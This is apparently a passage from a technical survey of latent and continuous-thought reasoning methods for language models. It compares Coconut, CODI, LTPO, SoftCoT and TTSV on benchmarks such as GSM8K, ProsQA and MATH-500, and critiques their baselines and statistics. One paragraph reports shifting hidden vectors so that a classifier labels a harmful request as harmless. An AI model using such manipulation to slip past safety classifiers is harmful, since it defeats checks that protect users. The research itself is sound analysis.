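Hao and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, far fewer than most of the models discussed so far. Besides GSM8K, they used two sets of logic puzzles about made-up concepts. ProntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. ProsQA, which they created, gives many statements of the form "every X is a Y" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The model has to find a path through the statements, and many paths lead nowhere.

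The table shows percentage accuracy. Pause tokens add positions but feed nothing back.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Same stages, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

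On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points and generated 14 tokens per problem instead of 49. On GSM8K, it lost by about 9 points. Zhang, Tang and colleagues closely reproduced these results in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), where Coconut scored 34.2% on GSM8K and 96.3% on ProsQA.

The ProsQA result made Coconut well known, but the thoughts contribute very little to it. A model trained through the same stages without thoughts scored 95.5%, so the curriculum accounts for 18.8 of the 20.3 points that Coconut gained over answering directly. Gradually removing the written steps seems to teach the model to solve these puzzles in a single pass.

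On GSM8K, by contrast, Coconut gained 17.6 points over answering directly. The curriculum alone gives 5.1 of them, pause tokens add 2.5, and feeding hidden states back adds the remaining 10.0. Some of those 10 points may come from the longer chain of computation, but a longer chain helps only if each vector passes useful results to the next. The 10 points may still overstate the benefit of the vectors, because iCoT, an earlier method that removes written reasoning more gradually and adds no vectors, reached 30.0% on GSM8K, only 4.1 points below Coconut.

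Hao and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose as they went from zero to one to two thoughts per step, and hoped that longer chains would solve harder problems. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. When the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21 in that study, Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while its speedup fell from 3.1× to 1.4×.

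### Can one thought hold several branches?

Hao and colleagues explain Coconut's success on ProsQA differently. If one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, the model can search many paths at once. For example, a small graph might have links from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and the model is asked whether A leads to E or to F. A model that writes out its reasoning has to name either B or C first, and if it names B, it ends up at D, which doesn't answer the question.

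Suppose each node has its own direction in the model's vector space. An ideal first thought would be ½B + ½C, and the second would be ½D + ½E. The second thought overlaps with E but not with F, so the model can answer after two steps without choosing a branch. This is breadth-first search, and the literature calls the mixed state a superposition.

According to Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that superposition lets transformers solve this kind of graph problem more efficiently, using a two-layer construction. Like the universality proofs for soft prompts, this proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

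To see what trained thoughts contain, Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words early and looked at the probability of each concept it might name. In one puzzle, "Alex" led to four concepts. After one thought, the most probable concept was "lempus", one of the four, at 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, but the path to "rorpus" goes through one of the other three. Hao and colleagues took this as evidence of breadth-first search, because a greedy search would have continued from "lempus".

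But a model that is merely uncertain also spreads its probabilities, and it may become more certain for other reasons. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with a control model that used pause tokens and the same curriculum. The control fed nothing back but showed the same pattern. When they kept the feedback but sometimes mixed in examples from other stages of the curriculum, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore doesn't require feedback and seems to come from the curriculum.

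When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from four pretrained models they had fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA, accuracy fell by at most one point. They also converted the hidden states at each thought into probabilities over the concepts in the puzzle. The final answer dominated from the start, whereas in a model trained to reason in words, the correct next concept dominated until the last step. The Coconut models seem to find the answer while reading the question and then carry it through the thoughts.

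Small transformers trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its thoughts assigned most of the probability to the correct next concept and much of the rest to neighbouring concepts, as superposition would predict. Width mattered more than depth. At about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model averaged 96.0%, while a narrow twelve-layer model averaged 72.4% and did almost as well without its thoughts.

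Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. They fed equal mixtures of randomly chosen words into Pythia-1B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. Early copies made very uncertain predictions from the mixtures, but later copies increasingly settled on one token in the last layers. This fits the finding that models given soft tokens mostly follow the highest-weighted word in the mixture.

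The from-scratch models also differed from the pretrained ones in their training objective. They had to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. This objective rewards keeping track of the search, and it makes the number of thoughts a cue for which node to name. Without thoughts, the model scored 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, so it probably often named some other node. Fine-tuning a pretrained model with the same objective would be a fairer comparison.

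### CODI: learning from a written solution in one stage

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected that Coconut's many training stages caused forgetting, and that errors from a badly learned stage carried over into the next. CODI trains one model in a single stage on two tasks. As the teacher, the model learns to write out a solution and the answer. As the student, using the same weights, it learns to produce six continuous thoughts and then the answer.

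CODI connects the two tasks at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's hidden states at that token can draw on every written step, while the student's can draw only on the thoughts. A third part of the loss measures the distance between the two sets of hidden states in every layer, and training changes the student to reduce it. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's solutions because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from it.

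With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning and 34.1% for Coconut, and was about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning. The written solutions in this comparison were bare equations such as "10 ÷ 5 = 2", which are short and easy to compress. When Shen and colleagues trained on solutions with full sentences, the Llama scores fell to 49.7% for CODI and 54.1% for written reasoning.

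Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 98.0%, while CODI scored 80.0%, about the same as written reasoning. CODI uses the same feedback loop but not the curriculum that gradually removes reasoning steps, which is more evidence that the curriculum produces Coconut's gain on ProsQA.

### Must vectors be bad at arithmetic?

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that Coconut's pattern of results follows from a trade-off. Writing a word removes small errors in the hidden state, whereas a continuous thought passes them on to the next step. For example, if a model has computed 172 and its hidden state is slightly off, it still writes "172", and the next step starts from exactly that number.

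The protection depends on how certain the model is. If the most probable token has probability p, its score exceeds that of the runner-up by at least log(p/(1 − p)). This is 4.6 when p is 0.99 but only 0.4 when p is 0.6, so a much smaller amount of noise can change the result. However, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option hardly explores the others.

Zou and colleagues also calculate how errors grow. Suppose each step adds random noise with variance σ² to each of the d numbers in the vector, and multiplies any existing error by L. After M steps, the expected squared error is:

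dσ² × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

Zou and colleagues define L as the most that a step can magnify a difference, so the formula gives an upper limit, and the true error could be much smaller. After six steps, the limit is 18 times the squared error of one step if L = 1.2, but only 2.6 times if L = 0.8, because each step then shrinks the earlier errors.

The matching theorem for written reasoning proves that small noise never changes a written chain, but it defines small noise as noise that doesn't change the chosen word, so the result is weaker than it seems. A running model also has no obvious source of fresh random noise at each step. CODI nearly matches written reasoning on GSM8K with six continuous thoughts, so any unavoidable loss must be small at that length, though the theory may matter more for long solutions.

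Their GPT-2 experiments are more informative. When they added noise to the hidden states, written reasoning kept its accuracy on GSM8K until the noise passed a threshold, while Coconut's accuracy fell with any noise. On ProsQA, Coconut's accuracy hardly fell. Zou and colleagues think this is because exploratory tasks tolerate imprecise states. The removal experiments suggest that Coconut barely uses its thoughts on ProsQA, which would be a simpler explanation.

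They also report that the most probable token at Coconut's thought positions usually has a probability below 0.6, which they interpret as the model holding several paths at once. But Coconut isn't trained to predict a word at those positions, so the low probability could just mean that the hidden state doesn't stand for any word.

Zou and colleagues claim to prove that latent reasoning needs a curriculum. Their proof comes close to assuming this conclusion, because it assumes that a model trained without a curriculum learns from thoughts that are worse than ideal by a fixed amount, and then shows that the model stays worse than ideal. CODI learns without a staged curriculum but still relies on written solutions, so these methods probably need some guidance from written reasoning.

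### Thoughts that collapse to the same point

In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) trained three Llama models with Coconut. Coconut almost matched written reasoning on the 3-billion-parameter model but fell 20 points behind it on the 8-billion-parameter one. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings. Small models often use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a last-layer hidden state looks somewhat like an embedding. Llama-3.1-8B uses two separate matrices, and its hidden states are a poor match for the embeddings its first layer normally receives.

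Liu and colleagues plotted six latent tokens for each of 20 problems in three dimensions. After two steps, Coconut's vectors for different problems had nearly merged into one point. A three-dimensional plot can hide small differences, but if the vectors really are the same for every problem, they can't hold partial results and can act only as a general signal, much like TTSV's shared prefix.

Their method, Latent Thoughts Tuning, keeps most of the reasoning in words and adds latent tokens only where the model is unsure of the next word. Each latent token is a compromise between a continuous thought and a soft token:

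latent token = α × hidden state + (1 − α) × probability-weighted average of word embeddings

The average moves the vector closer to the inputs the model can process, while the hidden state keeps information that no mixture of words would contain. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of arithmetic word problems. The last three rows are ablations, which Liu and colleagues ran only on the two larger models.

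| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 29.9 | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| Coconut | 25.2 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4 | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| With hidden states only | – | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| With pause tokens as latent tokens | – | 41.1 | 61.6 |
| Latent tokens in training, ignored in testing | – | 43.3 | 62.3 |

On the 8B model, latent tokens built from hidden states alone gave 45.3% accuracy, much worse than using no latent tokens and about 16 points below pause tokens, which carry no information about the problem. The full method scored 7.2 points higher than pause tokens, so the vectors' values do seem to help here. Ignoring the full method's latent tokens at test time lowered accuracy by almost as much, to near that of ordinary written reasoning, which suggests that training with them did little for the model's written reasoning.

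The 3B results are harder to interpret because the full method beat pause tokens by 11.3 points but written reasoning by only 1.9. Most of the apparent benefit over pause tokens therefore comes from pause tokens hurting performance.

### What happens when the thoughts are replaced?

Kshirsagar's chess experiment is the most thorough test of what continuous thoughts contain. Qwen3-14B first learned to explain a position in five written sections and then give a move. Coconut's curriculum then replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts and left the other three in words. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good legal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 38% after the initial training to 48% with the continuous thoughts and 61% after reinforcement learning, but the model chose the best move only about 10% of the time at every stage.

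Kshirsagar then replaced the four thoughts in several ways and counted legal moves in 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning. The final model scored 61% at first and 58% in a rerun, which gives an idea of how much the numbers vary.

| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before, % | Legal moves after, % |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48 | 58 |
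| Random vectors of the same size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Random vectors worked as well as real thoughts, so the model wasn't using anything the thoughts contained about the board. A larger test of the final model, on 1,000 board positions, confirmed this and found that removing the thought positions caused a small but real drop in performance. The collapse when zeros replaced the thoughts doesn't contradict this result. The model had never received an input of that size, and an unfamiliar input can disrupt a model even if the usual one holds no useful information.

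Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning helps mainly by shaping the weights during training. The experiment does show that the gain from reinforcement learning is in the weights, but it is less clear that the continuous thoughts helped shape them, since the rise from 38% to 48% could also have come from the extra training. Training a model through the same stages with pause tokens in place of continuous thoughts would help settle this. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning reached 52%, but that run also differed in length and learning rate.

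Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They replaced the written steps or continuous thoughts for each question with those from a different question. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap.

| Model | Written steps | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
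| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

Swapping the thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers but barely affected accuracy. The vectors therefore had some influence on the models, but did not make their answers correct more often.

In another test, Zhang, Tang and colleagues shifted the vectors just enough that a simple classifier labelled a harmful request as harmless, then checked whether the model's response changed as intended. On Llama 3 8B, it did 50% of the time when they shifted the written steps and 5% when they shifted the thoughts. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 12% and 10%.

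These tests are weaker than they appear because the models had learned to use continuous thoughts only on ProntoQA. Hao and colleagues' controls scored almost 100% on that task without continuous thoughts, so the models had little need to store information in them, and even less need to do so for general-knowledge questions.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They used Coconut to train Llama 3 8B on questions where the right option was C 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. They also added passages that hinted at the right answer to training data from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy was then nearly 100% when a test passage hinted at the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong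 answer.

Most models would learn such a strong bias, so the results need to be compared with written reasoning. The only such comparison comes from the first pass through the HotpotQA data, before any thoughts replaced written steps. At that point, about 20% of the answers followed the misleading hints, and nearly 100% did after the second pass. But by then the model had also seen the biased data twice. Training a second model on the same data with written reasoning throughout would separate the effect of replacing written steps from the effect of seeing the biased data again.

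Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026), in *Ablate-to-Validate*, extended content tests to models that process images. They trained two such models to produce vectors describing the depth of a scene before answering questions about it, and examined three existing systems with similar "visual thoughts". Their test replaces the vectors with zeros, random vectors, copies of the first vector, or the correct depth information.

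The models kept most of their improvement when the vectors were corrupted or replaced. Supplying the correct depth information brought only marginal gains in some cases. Random replacement alone can't show whether the models produced poor vectors or failed to use them. If poor vectors were the problem, correct ones should have helped a lot, so the models seem not to have learned to use them.

### Arithmetic, where the vectors matter more

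Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from several GPT-2 models at test time. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without the thoughts. "Mixed stages" is the version of Coconut whose training sometimes used examples from other stages.

| Model | ProsQA, with | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
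| Pause tokens as thoughts | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI lost far more from the removal than the model with pause tokens did. Removal takes away both the positions and their contents, so Aswal and colleagues also ran a test that keeps the positions. They gave the model one problem but replaced the hidden states at its thoughts with those it had computed for another problem with a different answer. On arithmetic, replacing all the thoughts moved the predictions of Coconut and CODI strongly towards the other problem's answer, even though the input text was unchanged. On ProsQA, it had almost no effect.

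This is good evidence that the thoughts carry information about the particular problem. It doesn't show that each thought holds one step of the reasoning, since pasting in a single thought had only a small effect. Aswal and colleagues also removed only the part of each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Accuracy on arithmetic fell, but it didn't change when they removed an equally large random part.

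The drop in accuracy after removing the vectors is a poor measure of what they contribute. Coconut scored 7.7% on GSM8K without its thoughts, while a model that Hao and colleagues trained on the same curriculum but without thoughts scored 21.6%. Much of Coconut's 28-point drop must therefore come from putting the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The version trained on mixed stages had sometimes practised writing out every step. Removing its thoughts raised its score by 8 points, almost to the 41.9% achieved with written reasoning, probably because it went back to reasoning in words.

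CODI's gain on GSM8K can be roughly divided between its changed weights and its thoughts. Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 model trained only to give answers scored 19.1%, while Aswal and colleagues' CODI model scored 25.6% without thoughts and 41.8% with them. Across the two studies, the changed weights account for about 6 points and the thoughts, including the positions they occupy, for up to 16.

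## How large are the gains when the methods are tested side by side?

TTSV, LTPO and SoftCoT all leave the main model frozen, so researchers can run them on the same model and the same problems. Two papers do this. Ye and colleagues compared LTPO with SoftCoT, LatentSeek and ordinary chain of thought. *From Noise to Diversity* re-ran TTSV, SoftCoT and LTPO with the same marking program and output limits. Neither comparison includes Soft Thinking or Coconut.

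### LTPO against SoftCoT and LatentSeek

Ye and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8K, MATH-500, ASDiv-Aug, AIME24 and AIME25. The table gives the average accuracy over all five. They tried LatentSeek with two prompts on two of the models, and for each of those models the table gives the better average. The last column shows how much of LTPO's gain over chain of thought comes from AIME24 and AIME25.

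| Model | Chain of thought | SoftCoT | LatentSeek | LTPO | LTPO's gain | Part from AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 48.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.5 | 38.6 | – | 46.4 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 54.6 | 51.6 | – | 55.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

LTPO has the best average on every model. But the average gives each 30-problem AIME set the same weight as GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, so one AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points and one GSM8K problem moves it by 0.015. Nearly all of the gain on Qwen-2.5-7B comes from three more AIME problems. LTPO solved five instead of three on the 2024 set and four instead of three on the 2025 set. On the same model, it solved six more problems than chain of thought on MATH-500 and five fewer on GSM8K.

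With Llama-3.1-8B, LatentSeek beat LTPO on GSM8K, MATH-500 and ASDiv-Aug, but it needed one prompt to win on MATH-500 and another to win on the other two. The choice of prompt mattered far more than the choice of method. LatentSeek scored 53.2% on GSM8K with one prompt and 83.7% with the other.

### Baselines that move more than the methods

The chain-of-thought baseline and LTPO also had different prompts. For the baseline, Ye and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. For LTPO, they used a longer instruction, closely based on SoftCoT's, to solve the problem efficiently in numbered steps with brief calculations. The gains in the table therefore combine the effects of the vectors and the wording. Untuned placeholders with LTPO's instruction account for more than half of the 6.3-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B.

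Some of the baseline scores look too low. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6% on the elementary problems in ASDiv-Aug, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 85.8%. In the SoftCoT paper, Xu and colleagues measured 86.8% for the same 8B model without soft thoughts. LTPO's 89.7% is ten points above the 79.6% baseline but only three above 86.8%.

Without any vectors, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.9% on GSM8K in the LTPO comparison, 79.6% in the SoftCoT paper and 85.8% in *From Noise to Diversity*. On MATH-500, it scored 48.6% in the LTPO comparison and 52.2% in *From Noise to Diversity*. The higher baseline on each benchmark exceeds LTPO's own score, which was 81.3% on GSM8K and 49.0% on MATH-500. The instruction was almost identical, but *From Noise to Diversity* puts it in the system message and marks answers more leniently. If the model doesn't box its answer, the marking program looks for phrases such as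 "the answer is" and, failing that, takes the last number in the output. Some of the difference may therefore come from correct answers that a stricter parser missed.

Baselines also explain why SoftCoT looks good in one paper and bad in another. The table shows accuracy without and with soft thoughts.

| Model and benchmark | SoftCoT paper | LTPO comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.7 → 85.8 | 88.6 → 85.3 |
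| Qwen2.5-7B, ASDiv-Aug | 87.2 → 88.9 | 91.7 → 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 49.7 → 60.6 | 72.6 → 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.6 → 81.0 | 76.9 → 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASDiv-Aug | 86.8 → 87.2 | 79.6 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrategyQA | 65.6 → 69.0 | 71.5 → 67.3 |

The scores with SoftCoT agree to within about two points in every row, so Ye and colleagues reproduced the method well. The scores without it, however, differ by up to 23 points. SoftCoT's largest gain with Qwen, on StrategyQA, becomes a loss of about ten points because the model answers much better with the other prompt. SoftCoT's gain in the original paper probably came largely from making up for a poor prompt.

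*Soft Reasoning* (2025), which tests a related method that searches over embeddings, also reports a smaller gain when the prompt contains worked examples. With no examples, the method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 53.0% to 79.4%, a gain of 26.4 points. With four examples, ordinary chain of thought reached 79.0% and the method 83.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. Ordinary chain of thought with four examples therefore did about as well as the method with none.

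LTPO's largest gain outside mathematics was on Date Understanding, where Qwen-2.5-7B went from 64.4% to 76.4%. The baseline is credible here, since Xu and colleagues measured 66.4% for the same model. A 12-point gain is too large to be chance on a benchmark that appears to have 250 questions. But Ye and colleagues report no result with untuned placeholders for this task, so the instruction could still explain part of the gain.

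### How much of a difference is noise?

A benchmark is a sample of problems, and a model would score a little differently on another sample of the same kind. If a model's true accuracy is p and the benchmark has n problems, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About two-thirds of such samples would give a score within one standard error of p. The standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27/500), or 2.0 percentage points, for 73% on MATH-500. It is 1.0 point for 85% on GSM8K and 5.5 points for 10% on one AIME paper.

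Comparing two methods on the same problems is somewhat more precise, because problems that both solve or both miss cancel out. Suppose two methods disagree on 45 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and one solves 25 of these while the other solves 20. The difference is one percentage point, with a standard error of about √45/500, or 1.3 points, so it could easily be due to luck.

The same reasoning applies to the two more AIME24 problems that LTPO solved than chain of thought with Qwen-2.5-7B. In the case most favourable to LTPO, it solved the same three problems as chain of thought and two others. If each of those two were equally likely to be solved by only LTPO or only chain of thought, LTPO would still get both one time in four.

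The combined results from all four models and both AIME papers are better evidence. Chain of thought solved 16 of 240 attempts, LTPO solved 28, and the untuned placeholders solved 14, so the instruction can't explain LTPO's gain. Luck is also a less likely explanation, although the results aren't independent because the four models worked on the same 60 problems. Tuning for each benchmark remains a concern, because trying a few settings of such a random method on 30 problems can easily add one or two correct answers. Ye and colleagues also used one fixed random seed throughout, so the table doesn't show how much LTPO's score varies from run to run.

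### The unified re-run

*From Noise to Diversity* tested the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, two mathematics models trained to follow instructions. In the table, each score for a trained method is an average over three seeds, and all scores use greedy decoding.

| Method | 1.5B: MATH-500 | 1.5B: GSM8K | 1.5B: AIME24 | 7B: MATH-500 | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
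| No vectors | 73.0 | 85.3 | 10.0 | 83.2 | 95.5 | 13.3 |
| TTSV | 72.3 | 84.1 | 6.7 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 15.6 |
| LTPO | 74.1 | 84.7 | 7.8 | 82.9 | 94.9 | 13.3 |
| SoftCoT | 72.9 | 84.8 | 8.9 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 17.8 |

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the largest gain is LTPO's 1.1 points with the smaller model. Nine of the 12 scores on these two benchmarks are below the baseline, including all six on GSM8K. The differences are about the size of the sampling error or smaller, so the trained vectors seem to have little effect. The smaller model still gets 27% of MATH-500 wrong, so a lack of room to improve can't fully explain this.

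The AIME24 gains that Ye and colleagues found for LTPO don't appear here either. LTPO averaged the same as greedy decoding on the larger model and slightly less on the smaller one.

The re-run may be a little unfair to the trained methods. It used the LTPO settings that Ye and colleagues had chosen for a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It trained TTSV on the 7B model with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that Kang and colleagues used for Qwen models, so the prefix would have moved much less from its random starting point. However, TTSV didn't help the 1.5B model, where the re-run used the original rate. SoftCoT used the same 1.5B model as its helper in both cases, so the smaller main model was paired with a copy of itself.

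A smaller problem is that the 7B scores for trained vectors come from a replication that used its own prompt, which may not exactly match the baseline's. In the paper's main comparison, which used five seeds, SoftCoT scored 82.9% on MATH-500 with the 7B model instead of 83.7%. Both scores are within a point of the baseline.

### SoftCoT on AIME24: 0% or 18%

The results of the two comparisons seem to conflict most on SoftCoT. Ye and colleagues found that it solved no AIME problems with any of their four models. In *From Noise to Diversity*, it averaged 18.0% on AIME24 over five seeds with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the best result of any trained method there.

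Ye and colleagues think SoftCoT collapsed because its projection had been trained on GSM8K and didn't work on competition problems. But the re-run also used a projection trained on GSM8K, which worked better than one trained on MATH. Training on easy problems is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. The two tests also differed in their training settings and their models, since Ye and colleagues used general-purpose ones.

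The zeros are unlikely to be due to chance, since ordinary chain of thought succeeded in 16 of the 240 attempts and SoftCoT in none. Something about the set-up must have hurt SoftCoT, perhaps the interaction between the trained vectors and general-purpose models, or perhaps the form in which the models gave their answers. Neither paper has an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

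The 18% is also only a small gain, equivalent to solving between five and six of the 30 problems, compared with four for greedy decoding. *From Noise to Diversity* gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but this measures only how the score varies with the seed on the same problems. The sampling error from having just 30 problems is about seven points.

### What a longer answer can do

A limit on output length can greatly lower a model's score. Ye and colleagues normally stopped each answer after 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, Qwen-3-14B solved 10% of the AIME problems whether it used chain of thought or LTPO. When they raised the limit to 64,000 tokens, chain of thought averaged 75% and LTPO 80%.

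The longer limit therefore led to 39 more of the 60 problems being solved, and adding LTPO led to another three. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that LTPO complements long written reasoning. That is possible, but even if LTPO failed none of the problems that were solved without it, a gain of three would occur by chance one time in eight.

The short limit probably affected easier problems as well. Qwen-3-14B scored 68.2% on MATH-500, below the 72.4% of Qwen-2.5-7B, an older model half its size. Qwen-3-14B likely scored lower because it writes longer solutions and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. LTPO raised its score to 73.0%, the method's largest gain on MATH-500 among the four models. LTPO's prompt includes an instruction to write brief steps, so much of this gain may come from solutions that now fit within the limit. Untuned placeholders with the same instruction reached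 71.2%.

The same doubt applies to TTSV's gains on Qwen3-4B. Researchers can rule it out by reporting how many answers reached the length limit, or by raising the limit until accuracy stops changing. A method that only shortens answers is still useful, but it doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

### A chat template the model never learned

TTSV's best-known results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which are base models, trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. A chat template adds markers to a prompt to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Using one with a model that has not been trained on it can lower accuracy a great deal.

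*From Noise to Diversity* tested both base models with a chat template and with plain text (the problem followed by the usual request to reason step by step). The table shows these scores alongside those of Kang and colleagues on MATH-500.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| TTSV paper, without a prefix | 51.0 | 39.4 |
| Re-run, chat template, no vectors | 52.2 | 34.4 |
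| Re-run, plain text, no vectors | 72.2 | 61.4 |
| TTSV paper, with the optimised prefix | 74.4 | 68.4 |

The baselines in the TTSV paper are close to the scores with a chat template and far below those with plain text. TTSV gained 23.4 points over its own baseline on the larger model and 29.0 on the smaller one, but only 2.2 and 7.0 over plain text. Deleting the template would give most of the improvement without any optimisation.

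Kang and colleagues' paper doesn't print the prompt, so their use of an unsuitable template is an inference from these scores. Several other results support it. When Gu and colleagues ran TTSV on the 7B model, their baseline was also 52.2%, and their optimised prefix scored slightly below plain text without a prefix. TTSV did nothing for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 or for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models in the re-run, all of which have learned a chat format.

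Some of the evidence points the other way. The 1.5B baselines differ by five points, so the two set-ups can't be identical. On AIME24, the 7B model scored 23.3% with the chat template and 6.7% with plain text. Kang and colleagues report 13.3%, which fits neither format well, although these scores represent only seven, two and four correct answers. The format mismatch also doesn't seem to lower scores on every benchmark.

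TTSV's remaining seven-point gain on the smaller model may be real, since the standard error of the difference is about three points. But the two scores come from different laboratories, and the prompts may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would optimise a prefix for the plain-text prompt and check whether accuracy still rises, which none of the published tests does.

Prompt format had a large effect on GSM8K scores. The 7B model scored 84.2% with plain text and 58.3% with the chat template, while the 1.5B model scored 77.9% and 37.5%. A method could more than double the smaller model's score over its chat-template score just by getting it to behave as it does with plain text.

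### Why Qwen2.5-Math is a poor model for headline results

Qwen2.5-Math can make large gains without soft prompts. Lowering entropy by changing all the weights helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as TTSV did. Kang and colleagues found that the same method gained only 0.2 points on average with Llama-3.1-8B, about as little as TTSV. The similar results from two very different methods suggest that the model and how it was prompted explain the difference between Qwen and Llama.

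Memorisation could add to the effect. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and Qwen2.5-Math came out in 2024 after training on a lot of mathematical text. If the model memorised some of the problems or their solutions, anything that restores its normal behaviour will also restore those answers. The side-by-side tests don't check for this, so a large gain on MATH-500 doesn't by itself show better reasoning on new problems. Memorisation is less likely on AIME25 for models released before 2025, but its 30 problems are too few to detect any but very large gains.

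### What each method costs

The methods also differ in the resources and model access they need. None of them can run on a service that accepts only text, because the user must at least be able to supply vectors or change hidden states.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each problem | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTSV | About 640 updates for MATH-500 | Reading 20 more input vectors | Input embeddings, and gradients through every layer during preparation |
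| LTPO | None, apart from choosing settings | Up to 20 passes over the prompt | Input embeddings and next-token probabilities |
| SoftCoT | Training a projection on solved problems | One pass through the helper | Input embeddings, gradients during training, and room for a second model |
| LatentSeek | None | Up to 10 rewritten and graded solutions | Last-layer hidden states and the output matrix |

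Preparing the prefix takes most of TTSV's compute, although Kang and colleagues describe the method as needing only "a few gradient updates". Twenty passes over 500 problems, with up to 256 tokens per problem in each pass, generate up to 2.56 million tokens, and backpropagation adds more compute. Answering all 500 problems once takes about 290,000 tokens at the average length that *From Noise to Diversity* measured for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. TTSV also needs a set of similar problems before it answers the first one. The compute per problem falls if the same prefix is reused for many later problems, and the transfer results suggest that it can be.

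Ye and colleagues timed the other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives seconds per problem.

| Method | GSM8K | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 5.8 | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| SoftCoT | 5.9 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| LTPO | 5.7 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| LatentSeek, first prompt | 49.0 | 872.5 | 708.4 |
| LatentSeek, second prompt | 61.8 | 1,002.3 | 512.4 |

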